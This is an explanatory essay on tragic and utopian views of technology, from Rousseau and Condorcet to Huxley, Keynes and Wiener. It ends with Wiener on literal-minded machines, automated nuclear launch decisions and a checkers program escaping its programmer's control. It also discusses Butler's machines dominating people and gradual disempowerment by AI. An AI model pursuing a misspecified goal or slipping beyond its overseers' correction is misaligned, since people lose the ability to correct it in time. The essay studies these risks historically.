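# Tragic and utopian views of technology, human happiness and the human species

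## What the tragic and utopian standpoints claim

The utopian and tragic standpoints are opposing views of how far people can rely on technology to improve human life. In the utopian view, people can rely on growing technical power, or make it reliable enough, to fulfil human wishes and make lives better. In the tragic view, nobody has good grounds for such reliance, because a well-meant technology that works exactly as planned can still defeat its own purpose or deprive people of something they valued. Both views are older than their names, and writers were already arguing about them in the eighteenth century. The argument has since moved from factory machinery to nuclear weapons, medicine and computers.

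Writers use both labels in different ways. Some use "tragic" for a view about human selfishness. Others use it for an observer's experience of seeing a hopeful invention turn out badly. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, used it for the recognition that nature offers human beings no special protection. "Utopian" is, if anything, vaguer. The philosopher Bernard Gendron gave one of the sharper statements of the modern technological version, dividing it into four claims: a post-industrial revolution in technology is under way, technical growth will continue, growth will end economic scarcity, and the end of scarcity will remove every major social evil. Someone can accept most of these claims but reject the last, arguing that cruelty and rivalry do not come only from want.

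The dispute conflates three questions: whether technology makes people happier, whether it preserves what counts as human, and whether anyone can guarantee either result. The answers can differ. A drug that left everyone content by dulling their curiosity would make people happier but erode what counts as human, and its makers might be able to guarantee both effects.

Claims about the future also differ in strength. A good outcome is *possible* if some course of events leads to it (p > 0), *likely by default* if it will probably come about without special effort to secure it (p > 1/2), and *guaranteed* if every course of events that could really happen leads to it (p = 1). Here p is the chance of a good outcome without special effort. Denying that a good outcome is guaranteed leaves every value of p below one open. A surgeon whose operation succeeds in 95 cases out of 100 cannot guarantee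 a recovery, but she is not predicting failure when she says so.

Holding the tragic standpoint does not by itself mean predicting ruin, and a moderate utopian need not claim that success is certain. Moderates on the two sides disagree about how high p is, how far effort can raise it, and how bad the remaining cases are. A risk of one in twenty may be acceptable for a knee operation but unacceptable for an irreversible event that happens once and affects everyone. The tragic standpoint also includes the claim that success itself can bring losses, which does not depend on p. For example, a labour-saving machine can save all the labour its maker promised and still leave its users without a skill they were proud of.

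### What makes a life go well

"Happier" is a loose word, so philosophers prefer "well-being", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes as what is ultimately good for a person. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity. In one thought experiment, a soul waiting to enter the world may choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, of any length. If only duration and intensity count, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, but many people say they would refuse it however long it lasted. John Stuart Mill answered this kind of objection by arguing that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, though critics reply that valuing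 a pleasure for its nobility means valuing something besides pleasure.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. Economists found this attractive because choices reveal preferences, while pleasure is private and hard to measure. Derek Parfit showed a problem with simply adding up satisfied desires. He imagined an addictive drug, free and always available, that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for itself every morning, and severe suffering in anyone who goes without. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day, so adding up satisfied desires implies that a person has a reason to become addicted. Later versions of the theory therefore give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, or count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts.

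On the remaining view, things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or people's desire for them. Critics usually object that these "objective list" theories are élitist, since they imply that something can benefit a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some philosophers compromise by counting an item on the list as good for a person only when that person also enjoys or wants it.

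A case that John Rawls made famous shows how the three theories differ. A brilliant Harvard mathematician, fully informed about her options, develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. If she is of sound mind, an informed-desire theorist has to say that counting grass is the best life for her. A hedonist will say that it depends on whether she enjoys counting grass more than she would enjoy mathematics. Someone who believes in objective goods such as knowledge and achievement will say that she is wasting her life, however content she is.

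The choice of theory affects what evidence can show. Psychologists mostly measure contentment or satisfaction with life, using questionnaires and self-reports. If people with better machines reported no more contentment than their grandparents did, that would be a serious problem for a hedonist who expects machines to make lives better, but much less of a problem for someone who counts longer lives and wider knowledge as goods in themselves.

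### Three senses of "human"

The adjective "human" has several meanings too, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* this often goes unnoticed. In the biological sense, a human is a member of *Homo sapiens*, the species that split from the rest of its lineage an estimated 150,000 years ago. In another sense, humans are beings with certain characteristic capacities: reason, language, the use of symbols, freedom of the will, and a particular kind of moral motivation. The two senses may not have applied to the same creatures for most of prehistory, because symbol use and complex toolmaking may have become fully established only about 50,000 years ago.

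The word can also refer to taking part in a human way of life, understood from the perspective of those living it. Language matters in this sense because it reshapes other capacities, including perception, emotion and planning, and makes possible practices that creatures without it lack. There may be no single human way of life, however. Work by Jürgen Habermas and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz suggests that people live only as humans of a particular time and culture.

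Technology could make future beings human in some of these senses but not in others. Descendants with heavily edited genes might still belong to the species but lack some familiar capacity or have new ones. A machine might reason and talk without belonging to the species. People might keep their bodies and mental abilities but lose the work, child-rearing and mourning that shaped their grandparents' lives. Anyone who claims that humanity will or will not survive therefore needs to specify which sense they mean.

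None of the three senses settles why survival would be good. Evolutionary biology doesn't describe a finished form that humans ought to reach, and it takes a further argument to show that a human capacity is valuable. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle, openly accepts this. She holds that people must use their own ethical judgement to decide which beings are fully human, and that having human parents is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this makes it unclear what the idea of human nature still contributes.

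### Sowell's two visions of human nature

The words "tragic" and "utopian" have a different meaning in debates about politics. The American economist Thomas Sowell contrasts a "constrained" vision of human nature with an "unconstrained" one in *Visions of Man* (1987), which Reason excerpted from his book *A Conflict of Visions*. Steven Pinker renamed them the Tragic Vision and the Utopian Vision in *The Blank Slate* (2002), and argued that the new sciences of human nature favour the tragic side. For Sowell, a vision comes before argument, and in lines that Econlib quotes from the book, he describes it as more like a hunch or "gut feeling" than an exercise in logic.

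Sowell takes Adam Smith as his model of the constrained vision. Smith imagined an earthquake that swallowed China. A humane European would express his sorrow, reflect on the vanity of human labours and then sleep soundly, but he would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Smith asked how people who feel this way still come to act decently, without proposing to change the feeling. His answer was honour, moral principle and, in economic life, competition. This is why Sowell says that the constrained vision deals in trade-offs rather than solutions.

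William Godwin, who published *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* in 1793, represents the utopian side. Godwin knew that people were selfish, but he thought circumstances had made them so, including the very rewards that societies use to manage selfishness. He believed people could learn to put the greater interest of others before their own, and he saw incentives as a poor stopgap that delayed the real cure. The Marquis de Condorcet likewise expected human improvement to continue without any limit that anyone could name. People who hold this view look for special causes of war and poverty, since they believe nothing in human nature makes them permanent, while people with a constrained vision find both unsurprising and look for the special causes of peace and wealth.

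Sowell warns that his two visions divide a continuum and that real thinkers mix them. He describes Marxism as constrained in its view of much of the past and unconstrained in its view of much of the future.

Both visions concern human nature and the institutions that suit it, so neither implies a particular view of machines. A person can take a tragic view of people and still be hopeful about technology. An article in The Conversation describes Elon Musk as a mixed case because he wants a settlement on Mars in case human selfishness destroys the Earth, yet would trust the settlers with direct democracy. His plan combines a grim view of people with great confidence in rockets. Bill Gates, in the same article, leans towards the tragic view of people and tries to improve the world by harnessing self-interest. It is just as coherent to think people are naturally good and distrust machines, since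 someone who believes, with Jean-Jacques Rousseau, that society corrupts people can count machines among the things that corrupt them.

The article also asserts that science and history support the tragic vision, citing some 50 million deaths in the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Those deaths may be evidence about attempts to remake society, but they don't show whether a vaccine or an engine will do what its makers hoped.

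### When technology turns out tragically

In *Tragedies of Technology*, Grossarth and Grunwald (2026) offer what they describe as the first systematic account of technology's tragic consequences. They write for technology assessment, the discipline that studies how new technologies affect societies. They insist that tragedy lies in how someone experiences an outcome, not in the device itself, and that upbringing and literature shape this experience. The Western classical tradition may have taught its readers to see events as tragic, and scholars still dispute whether Chinese traditions do the same.

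Within those limits, they set two necessary conditions for a tragedy of technology. First, someone, whether an inventor, a company or a journalist, must have made a promise with an existential dimension, such as more freedom, a cure for disease, an end to hunger or peace. Second, a tragic effect must follow, whether after minutes or centuries. A roof tile that falls and kills a passer-by causes a terrible accident, but ordinarily not a tragedy of technology, because nobody promised that roof tiles would end fatal accidents. Pride is not required. They suggest that the better model in the Greek myth is Daedalus, who built wings for the sound purpose of escaping from prison and then watched his son Icarus die using them.

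There are two kinds of tragic effect. In a *first-order tragedy*, a technology brings about the opposite of the good it was meant to do. Synthetic ammonia, which offered a way to relieve hunger, was also used as a weapon in the First World War. In a *second-order tragedy*, a technology gradually changes how people live, for instance by limiting what they can do, and they feel the change as a loss. Recent writing on "gradual disempowerment" by artificial intelligence describes such a change. Grossarth and Grunwald concede that second-order effects are harder to establish, since observers seldom agree that a loss has occurred or that technology caused it.

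Their main first-order example is the crash of Germanwings flight 9525. The official account is *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that intruders could not force. On 24 March 2015, on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, the captain left the cockpit. Within half a minute of the door closing, the co-pilot, who was suffering from a mental disorder with psychotic symptoms, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and he kept the door locked. The cockpit recorder picked up the entry buzzer, then knocking, then violent blows. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 144 passengers and six crew. (Grossarth and Grunwald give 157 dead, which does not match the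 investigators' count.) The rule-makers had not fully considered a threat from inside the cockpit, and the door they required to keep attackers out prevented anyone from stopping the co-pilot.

Even so, the BEA recommended no change to the door. Its investigators considered fingerprint access, a key for a pilot leaving the cockpit, and a door placed behind the lavatory, but concluded that these would weaken security or add cost for little or no security benefit. They judged an attack from the cabin to be a greater danger than a repeat of this crash, so they thought the lock still made aircraft safer overall, though it could not guarantee safety. The BEA's eleven recommendations dealt with other matters, including the medical evaluation of pilots, insurance against losing a licence, and medical confidentiality.

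Grossarth and Grunwald collect many more reversals, including asbestos, the atomic bomb and climate change. These cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they prove that reversals happen but cannot show how common they are. Nobody has counted the inventions that worked as promised, and Grossarth and Grunwald themselves credit technology with successes against infant mortality and hunger. Their material supports the statement that technology removes tragedy "never with guaranteed success", but gives much less support to their further claim that technology *often* sets off new tragedies.

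They add a warning about second-order complaints, in which people may project the troubles of their lives onto technology and name it as the only cause. "Robots are taking away our jobs" leaves out the managers who decided to use the robots. A parent who blames a tablet for a child's attention disorder may be overlooking the decision to give the child the tablet so early. The warning is fair, but technology can still be part of the cause. The manager could not have chosen robots before somebody built them, and she may have little choice if a competitor has already bought them.

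## The promise of mechanical progress and its first critics, 1750 to 1940

In 1750 the Academy of Dijon awarded its essay prize to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, then an obscure writer from Geneva, for his *Discourse on the Sciences and the Arts*. The academy had asked whether the revival of the sciences and the arts had purified morals. Rousseau answered that advances in learning had corrupted people's souls in every age and country, as regularly as the moon moves the tides.

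Rousseau's evidence came mostly from military history. Egypt, Greece, Rome and Constantinople all cultivated learning and later fell to invaders, and China fell to the Tartars although it gave its highest offices to scholars. Sparta, he claimed, drove out its artists and kept its virtue. To explain the pattern, he argued that politeness trains people to hide what they feel, so nobody recognises a false friend until it is too late, and that societies that prize talent fail to honour honesty. In a footnote he added the idea most relevant to technology, that every new need is a chain. He wrote that Alexander the Great kept a fishing people dependent by making them give up fishing and eat what other peoples ate.

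To conclude that learning makes people unhappy, Rousseau has to show that virtue declines as learning advances, that learning causes the decline, and that people cannot be happy without the virtue they have lost. His history supports these claims only weakly. He picked the cases that suited him, and defeat in war is an odd measure of morals, especially when he calls the conquerors of China ignorant and coarse. Even a real correlation could have come from wealth, which pays for painters and may also soften soldiers. Most of his targets are poets and philosophers, not inventors. He thought a bad poet might have done better as a clothmaker, and the one machine he singles out for attack is the printing press. These objections don't affect the claim in his footnote about needs that whoever supplies what people have come to need gains power over them, because it doesn't depend on any decline in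 morals.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician, made the opposite case while hiding from the French revolutionary government, which had ordered his arrest in October 1793. He died in a prison cell the next year. The last chapter of his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind* begins with the rule that a philosopher may forecast the human future from the past, provided he claims no more certainty than his observations support.

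Condorcet argues that knowledge accumulates, schooling spreads it, and better knowledge produces better medicine, tools and laws. He blames uncontrolled passions on bad habits, miscalculation or ignorance of how to govern them, and he traces every vice to a country's laws, institutions and prejudices. Once those improve, he argues, people will behave better, and prosperity itself will incline them to kindness. He concludes that nature has linked truth, happiness and virtue "by a chain which cannot be broken".

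The argument depends mostly on the claim about vice. If someone can know all the relevant facts, calculate correctly and still choose cruelty, knowledge can grow without virtue. Condorcet himself gave evidence that makes the claim harder to defend. He ranked the French and the Anglo-Americans as the most enlightened peoples on Earth, and in the same chapter he described the treachery, monopolies and bloodthirsty contempt that Europeans had shown in Africa and Asia. He expected freer trade and wider enlightenment to end this. He also thought some tribes might dwindle and vanish as Europeans spread, and he didn't count that against progress.

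Condorcet addressed the objection that if prosperity lets populations grow, they may eventually outrun the food supply, and humanity may swing forever between plenty and misery. He answered that the limit was very distant, that nobody could say how much food future science would produce, and that by then people would understand that they owed their children happiness and not merely existence. Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) partly to refute him.

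Condorcet distinguished two meanings of "indefinite" improvement in the length of life. The average lifespan might keep rising towards a ceiling it never reaches, or it might eventually pass any given number. He admitted he did not know which. Yet he insisted that the average would rise for ever unless some physical upheaval of the Earth prevented it, which goes further than his own rule about certainty permits. He has been right about the direction so far, since French life expectancy at birth has risen from roughly 30 years or less in his day to above 80 now, but this does not prove the link between knowledge and virtue.

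### Etzler's paradise and Thoreau's reply

John Adolphus Etzler, a German immigrant to the United States, promised results in ten years, whereas Condorcet had given no date. In *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men*, first published in Pennsylvania in the 1830s, Etzler offered everyone palaces, gardens, floating islands, travel at a thousand miles a day and much longer lives, all without work or payment.

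Etzler supported the promise with arithmetic. He assumed that the wind supplies, on average, the power of one horse for every 100 square feet of surface facing it. A barrier 200 feet high and a mile long, with an area of about a million square feet, would therefore catch the power of 10,000 horses. He counted a horse as ten men and doubled the result because men must rest half the time, which made 200,000 men. One such barrier for each of the globe's 200 million square miles would yield the work of 40 trillion men, or 80,000 times the muscle power of everyone alive. Tides, waves and sunlight concentrated by mirrors would add more. Because the wind sometimes drops, he proposed to store its energy and release it later, as a clock does with a raised weight. The first community of three or four thousand people would finance itself by selling twenty-dollar shares.

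The American writer Henry David Thoreau reviewed the second English edition of Etzler's book in *Paradise (to be) Regained* in 1843. He enjoyed the book's ambition but mocked its calculations, pointing out, for instance, that Etzler credited the waves with a hundred times the power of the wind that raises them. He added that the ten years had already passed without producing the promised paradise, apparently for lack of money.

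Thoreau's serious objection concerned the order of reform. Etzler expected people to improve once their circumstances had been put right, while Thoreau thought that people should reform themselves first and that circumstances would then come right. He thought the chief fault of Etzler's paradise was that it aimed only at comfort and pleasure. "A moral reform must take place first", he wrote, and after it people would no longer need the mechanical one. Even if the machines worked, somebody would have to persuade people to build and use them, which might stretch Etzler's ten years to ten thousand. When Etzler wrote that future residents would get their daily goods by a short turn of some crank, Thoreau answered that each person has a "crank within" that no machine can turn.

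Thoreau is persuasive when he says that a power station cannot supply self-command, but much less so when he adds that nobody can escape any labour without performing it. A pump removes the labour of carrying water, and a household that no longer spends its mornings at the well gains those hours whether or not its members are virtuous. Nor would good character have made mechanical reform unnecessary, since honest people also die of cholera when a city has no sewers. Thoreau also rejected Etzler's reliance on associations, on the ground that nothing gets done except by one man, but building a city's sewers takes many people working together.

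### Butler's evolving machines

Unlike Etzler and Thoreau, Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in New Zealand, did not take it for granted that people would remain in charge of the machines. According to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after his arrival and published a dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper in 1862. In June 1863 the same newspaper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The letter's argument has six steps.

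1. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. The watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. The little knob under a tobacco pipe is the remnant of a flat base on which pipes once stood.
2. Machines develop much faster than living things. It took only a few ages to get from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day.
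3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and this will be to machines what intellect has been to humans.
4. More and more people spend their lives tending machines, so humans grow dependent on them.
5. Machines depend on humans too, for repair, fuel and above all reproduction. They will therefore treat people kindly, as a farmer treats his livestock, and people will probably be better off domesticated than they are now.
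6. Well-wishers of the human species should destroy every machine at once. If that is impossible, people have already lost their freedom.

The letter is partly a joke, and it is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant its final call to arms. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and in the preface to the revised edition he recalls that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. The novel describes a country whose people once read a treatise on the danger of machines, fought a civil war over it and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

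The treatise in the novel strengthens several steps of the argument. Machines need human help to reproduce, but red clover needs the bumble-bee, and nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. If people lost all their machines and all knowledge of mechanics, they would be extinct in six weeks. People who improve their machines prosper and those who fall behind are ruined, so nobody can safely stop. Most people will accept this as long as they get better food and clothing at a lower price. Butler also included a reply, in which a second Erewhonian writer argues that machines are limbs kept outside the body, a spade being a lengthened forearm, and that destroying them would cripple humanity.

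Butler's argument works even if machines have no wishes. Selection requires only that people copy some designs and drop others, just as natural selection works on clover, which has no wishes either. Dependence on machines can grow for the same reason, and competitors still create pressure to adopt them, since a manufacturer who refuses an engine loses his customers to other manufacturers. The test in Butler's last step also still applies, because a population that would starve without its machines cannot give them up, whatever goes on inside them.

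The comfortable ending fails because a farmer feeds his sheep for their wool and mutton, while a machine that wants nothing has no motive to look after anyone. Kind treatment would have to come from the machines' owners, so the question becomes how they treat the people who depend on them. "Supremacy" also changes its meaning, since machines without wishes cannot rule, though they may leave people unable to live without them.

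Butler's assurance that machines would treat people kindly is doubtful even if machines do have interests. He bases it on their need for human help in reproducing, but admits that this need may end, because nothing would please people more than machines that breed. By his own argument, the protection lasts only until engineers build them. His comparison of people to livestock is weaker still, since he defends it by asserting that eating meat has added far more to animals' happiness than it has taken away. Later writers who welcomed machines as humanity's successors kept that idea from Butler but dropped his call for war against them.

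### Simmel and Freud on progress that disappoints

Butler's people lose control of what they have made, but the German sociologist Georg Simmel described a loss that can happen while people remain fully in control. In *The Concept and Tragedy of Culture* (1911), he distinguished objective culture, the tools, books, laws, sciences and works of art that people have produced, from subjective culture, a person's development through absorbing some of these. He argued that a mind needs objects outside itself to develop, but that these objects, once made, develop by a logic of their own. One technique requires the next, specialists refine methods beyond any purpose the methods served, and industry produces goods that create an artificial need for themselves.

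The stock of cultural objects can grow without limit, because each generation adds to it and many people contribute at once, but one person can absorb only a limited amount in a lifetime. If that limit is A and the stock is S, the share a person can absorb, A/S, falls towards zero as S grows. Simmel's modern person therefore lives among countless things that she can neither make her own nor dismiss, because each belongs in principle to her culture. He called this tragic, not merely sad, because the destructive force comes from the same activity that makes culture possible, which means there is no malfunction to repair.

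This fraction shows less than it seems to, because it can fall even as the amount a person absorbs rises. Someone who reads fifty good books is no worse read because a million more exist. People also benefit from things they have never absorbed, as patients do when they take antibiotics without knowing chemistry. Simmel's argument therefore also requires that people *feel* what they have not absorbed as a burden or a reproach. Some plainly do, but he was interpreting modern life and did not measure how common the feeling is. The loss he described would today count as a second-order tragedy, which is difficult to prove.

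In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, traced suffering to three sources: the power of nature, the weakness of the body, and people's relations with one another. Technology had greatly increased people's power over nature and had given them some help with the body. With his tools, lenses and engines, man had become "a kind of prosthetic God", yet people did not seem any happier. Freud concluded only that power over nature is not the sole condition of happiness, and he expressly refused to infer that technical progress is worthless.

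Freud then weighed the benefits of technology against a pessimist's objections. The telephone lets a parent hear the voice of a child who lives hundreds of miles away, and a telegram brings news that a friend has come safely through a long voyage. The pessimist replies that without the railway the child would never have left town, and without steamships the friend would not have sailed, so these inventions cure a harm that other inventions caused. Freud compared the pleasure to that of sticking a bare leg out of bed on a cold night and then pulling it back under the covers. The pessimist adds that lower infant mortality has forced couples to limit births, so that they raise no more children than before and have strained their marriages.

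These examples leave things out. The child had reasons for taking the train, perhaps a job or a husband, and the telephone eases the separation without taking away what she gained by leaving. The point about infant mortality counts only the children whom parents raise, but a couple who have three children and raise all three are in a very different position from a couple who have six and lose three. But the pessimist shows that nobody can add up the benefits of inventions one at a time, since part of the value of each may lie in repairing the damage done by another.

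Freud's deeper explanation for unhappiness concerned guilt rather than machines. Life in society requires people to restrain their sexual and aggressive impulses, and he thought the restrained aggression turns inward as guilt. In his view, more civilisation therefore brings more guilt, even when everything works. This explanation rests on his theory of the mind, which many psychologists reject. His observation that happiness had failed to rise has held up better as a question for research, but he had no surveys to test it with, and researchers began to collect the relevant evidence only decades later.

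### Forecasts of leisure and of a divided humanity

In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal tried to describe what technological success would look like. He warned readers to separate "the future of desire" from "the future of fate", and predicted that people would settle in hollow globes in space, replace their failing bodies with mechanical parts and eventually join their brains into compound minds. He expected some people to prefer a balanced and recognisably human life while others pressed on beyond it, and thought humanity might split into two species. In one of his outcomes, the old species keeps the Earth and the new one manages it from space as a human zoo, so skilfully that the inhabitants never notice. Bernal found this prospect tolerable. It resembles the comfortable domestication by machines that Butler described, except that the keepers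 are descended from people and certainly have wishes.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Depression began, John Maynard Keynes predicted that the standard of living in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. This would require annual growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. He assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. People would then work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mostly because they would be miserable with nothing to do. He viewed the end of scarcity "with dread", because human beings had evolved to struggle for subsistence and would have to learn to live without the struggle.

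The income forecast has come true with less than four years left. According to long-run estimates from the Maddison Project at the University of Groningen, output per person, adjusted for inflation, is about four and a half times its 1930 level in Britain and nearly six times in the United States. This growth came despite a world war and a fourfold rise in world population.

The forecast of working hours has failed. Full-time workers in both countries worked roughly 47 or 48 hours a week in the late 1920s, according to the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns. The following OECD averages for 2024 cover all workers, including part-timers.

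| Country | Hours per worker in the year | Averaged over 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1,800 | about 35 |
| Britain | about 1,500 | about 29 |
| Germany | about 1,330 | about 26 |
| Keynes's forecast for 2030 | 780 | 15 |

Even these figures make him look more accurate than he was in one respect, because far more women now do paid work. Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimated in *A Century of Work and Leisure* (2009) that leisure per person in the United States rose by only four or five hours a week over the twentieth century.

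Machines supplied enough output to allow a much shorter working week, but people did not take it, or could not. Keynes had partly anticipated the reason. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and needs for things that make them feel superior to others, which may have no limit. He expected absolute needs to dominate. Rising expectations and the cost of housing may also have played a part, and some people like their jobs.

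### Wishes met in *Brave New World*

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), Mustapha Mond, one of ten Controllers who run the World State, explains that the government once experimented with leisure by putting the whole of Ireland on a four-hour working day. This caused unrest, and people took more soma, the drug that keeps citizens cheerful. The state went back to longer hours and now suppresses the thousands of labour-saving inventions it has.

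In Brave New World, technology works as the rulers intend. The state grows its citizens in bottles, sorts them into five castes before birth and teaches them in their sleep to like their future lives. Disease has gone and old age no longer shows. Mustapha Mond, one of the rulers, says that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". In exchange they have given up family, serious art, religion and free scientific inquiry. John, an outsider who grew up on a reservation with a volume of Shakespeare, tells Mond that he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom, and accepts that he is claiming the right to be unhappy.

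Adherents of the three theories of well-being would judge this world differently. A hedonist has little to object to if the citizens really are as cheerful as they seem. A desire theorist must either approve or explain why desires implanted during sleep should not count. Only someone who believes in objective goods can easily say what is missing, and nearly everyone who lives there would disagree. The citizens are still *Homo sapiens*, but they have lost the human way of life, and the lower castes have also lost some human capacities, which the state deliberately stunts by depriving embryos of oxygen.

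*Brave New World* is not evidence that contentment requires shallowness, because a novelist can make his contented people as shallow as he likes. Its world also came about through political decisions, since the Controllers chose stability over freedom and used biology to enforce that choice. A utopian can reply that other rulers, or a society without rulers, would have used the same biology differently. Huxley later agreed in part. In a 1946 foreword, he wrote that the book's most serious defect was that John could choose only between an insane life in utopia and a primitive one in the village. He sketched a third possibility, a community that used science and technology as though they had been made for man.

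## Whether machines and technique obey human purposes, 1948 to 1979

Huxley's third possibility assumes that people can make science and technology serve purposes they have chosen. Norbert Wiener, who had spent part of the Second World War on the mathematics of aiming anti-aircraft guns, doubted this would be easy. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he described his new field as the general study of control and communication in animals and machines. Some people hoped the field would improve people's understanding of society enough to outweigh the power it would concentrate in a few hands. Wiener called this "a very slight hope" and refused to do any more military work.

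### Progress on a doomed planet

In his popular book *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener based his view of progress on the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy, a measure of disorder, tends to increase in any isolated system. Heat spreads until everything has the same temperature, and then no temperature difference remains to drive an engine.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell had imagined a way round the second law of thermodynamics. Tiny beings guard two doors in a container of gas, and let fast molecules through one door and slow molecules through the other. One side becomes hot and the other cold, and the difference could run an engine for ever. Wiener explained why this fails. The beings need light to see the molecules, but the light gradually comes into equilibrium with the gas. After that it carries no information about where the molecules are,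 so the beings can't keep sorting them unless fresh light arrives from outside.

The Earth receives fresh light from outside because the Sun is thousands of degrees hotter than the ground. Plants use the sunlight to build up order, and animals, people and machines all add to it. But this order is local and lasts only while conditions allow. Wiener concluded that life on Earth will certainly end and that no progress is ever secure. "This is no defeatism, it is rather a sense of tragedy", he wrote in a passage that Steve Heims quotes in his introduction to the 1989 edition. Wiener compared people to shipwrecked passengers on a doomed planet, who can still behave decently and treat their brief existence as supremely valuable.

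The physics supports less than Wiener's tone suggests. The second law of thermodynamics rules out progress that lasts for ever, but the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, so the law has almost no bearing on the chance of a good outcome in the next thousand. Wiener himself pointed out that a moderate supply of energy can make possible an enormous local gain in order. Heims adds that the chemist Ilya Prigogine and his colleagues later found that orderly patterns arise spontaneously in systems far from equilibrium, which makes order look less like a heroic struggle. Physical order is also different from human good, since a prison camp can be very well organised.

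Wiener also made an argument about the use of resources over generations. He compared the four centuries since the European voyages of discovery to the Mad Hatter's tea party in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, where the guests move to clean places whenever they have used up the tea and cakes. When Alice asks what they will do when they get back to the beginning, the March Hare changes the subject. Wiener thought people had altered their surroundings so much that they now had to alter themselves, since nobody could return a New Hampshire farm to the self-sufficiency it had in 1800. He was pessimistic, but he thought civilisation might last a long time if people recognised the new needs and used the new means of meeting them.

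### "The Monkey's Paw"

Wiener's other argument, which does not depend on physics, is that a machine works towards the goal people actually put into it, and this may differ from the goal they had in mind. His favourite illustration was "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 horror story by W. W. Jacobs, which he retold at length in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964).

A sergeant-major back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. He is about to throw it on the fire when the husband takes it and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, a visitor from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed him. The company admits no responsibility but offers them £200 in sympathy. The parents wish for their son to come back. That night they hear a knock and somehow know that he has not returned in the flesh, so they use the last wish to send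 him away.

Many events would have satisfied the father's wish as he worded it, including a legacy, a prize and compensation for a dead son. He wanted the money and his family left as it was, but he mentioned only the money, because nobody who wishes for £200 thinks to add that his son should survive. The second wish goes wrong in the same way, since the parents ask for their son's return without saying in what condition. A longer and more careful wish would help only as far as its author could list everything he cared about. Later writers on the fragility of human values took this difficulty much further.

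The story differs from the case of machines in one respect. The holy man who enchanted the paw wanted to teach people not to defy fate, so he rigged the wishes to go wrong, whereas a machine has no intention to harm anyone. Wiener contrasted a "Manichaean" devil, who bluffs and changes his tactics when people begin to understand them, with an "Augustinian" devil, who stands only for disorder and human ignorance. A machine that follows instructions literally is of the Augustinian kind. Once its owners find the fault, they can correct it, and the fault will not change in response.

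An indifferent process can still do harm. If the quickest way to get £200 involves the son's death, and the process gives his life no weight, nothing steers it toward a slower way. How often the quickest way is harmful depends on the task, and we can't learn that from a horror story.

Wiener worried most about using machines in war. He believed that the United States and the Soviet Union might be considering machines that would decide when to launch atomic weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, and it would pursue victory as the games defined it, even if its own side were exterminated, unless the definition required survival. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic bombs, so the people writing the rules would have to guess at the damage. Wiener suspected that generals and missile companies would prefer low guesses. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong,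 2004) describes one estimate from the period. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a nuclear war would kill between 40 and 80 million American civilians, and argued that with proper preparation the survivors could soon restore something close to their former standard of living. A machine trained on a game that scored this outcome as a win would learn to treat it as acceptable.

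### Machines too fast to correct

People usually get what they want in stages. They compare the result so far with what they expected, and change course if something looks wrong. In Wiener's phrase, "the feedback goes through us". The father in the story could not do this, because he learned what his wish involved only after it had come true.

Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, that automatic machines could take this opportunity away. These machines were spreading quickly. According to Hong, American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later.

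Wiener's main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. A simple program of this kind gives every legal move a score, such as

score = w₁ × (pieces gained) + w₂ × (freedom to move) + w₃ × (squares controlled),

and plays the move with the highest score. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ state how much each consideration counts. If they never change, an opponent can learn the program's habits and beat it with the same trick every time. A learning program also goes back over past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. He concluded that it had escaped from its maker's fully effective control.

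He accepted that people might in principle be able to understand everything such a machine did. His worry was that they would understand it too late. People can correct a machine only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done.

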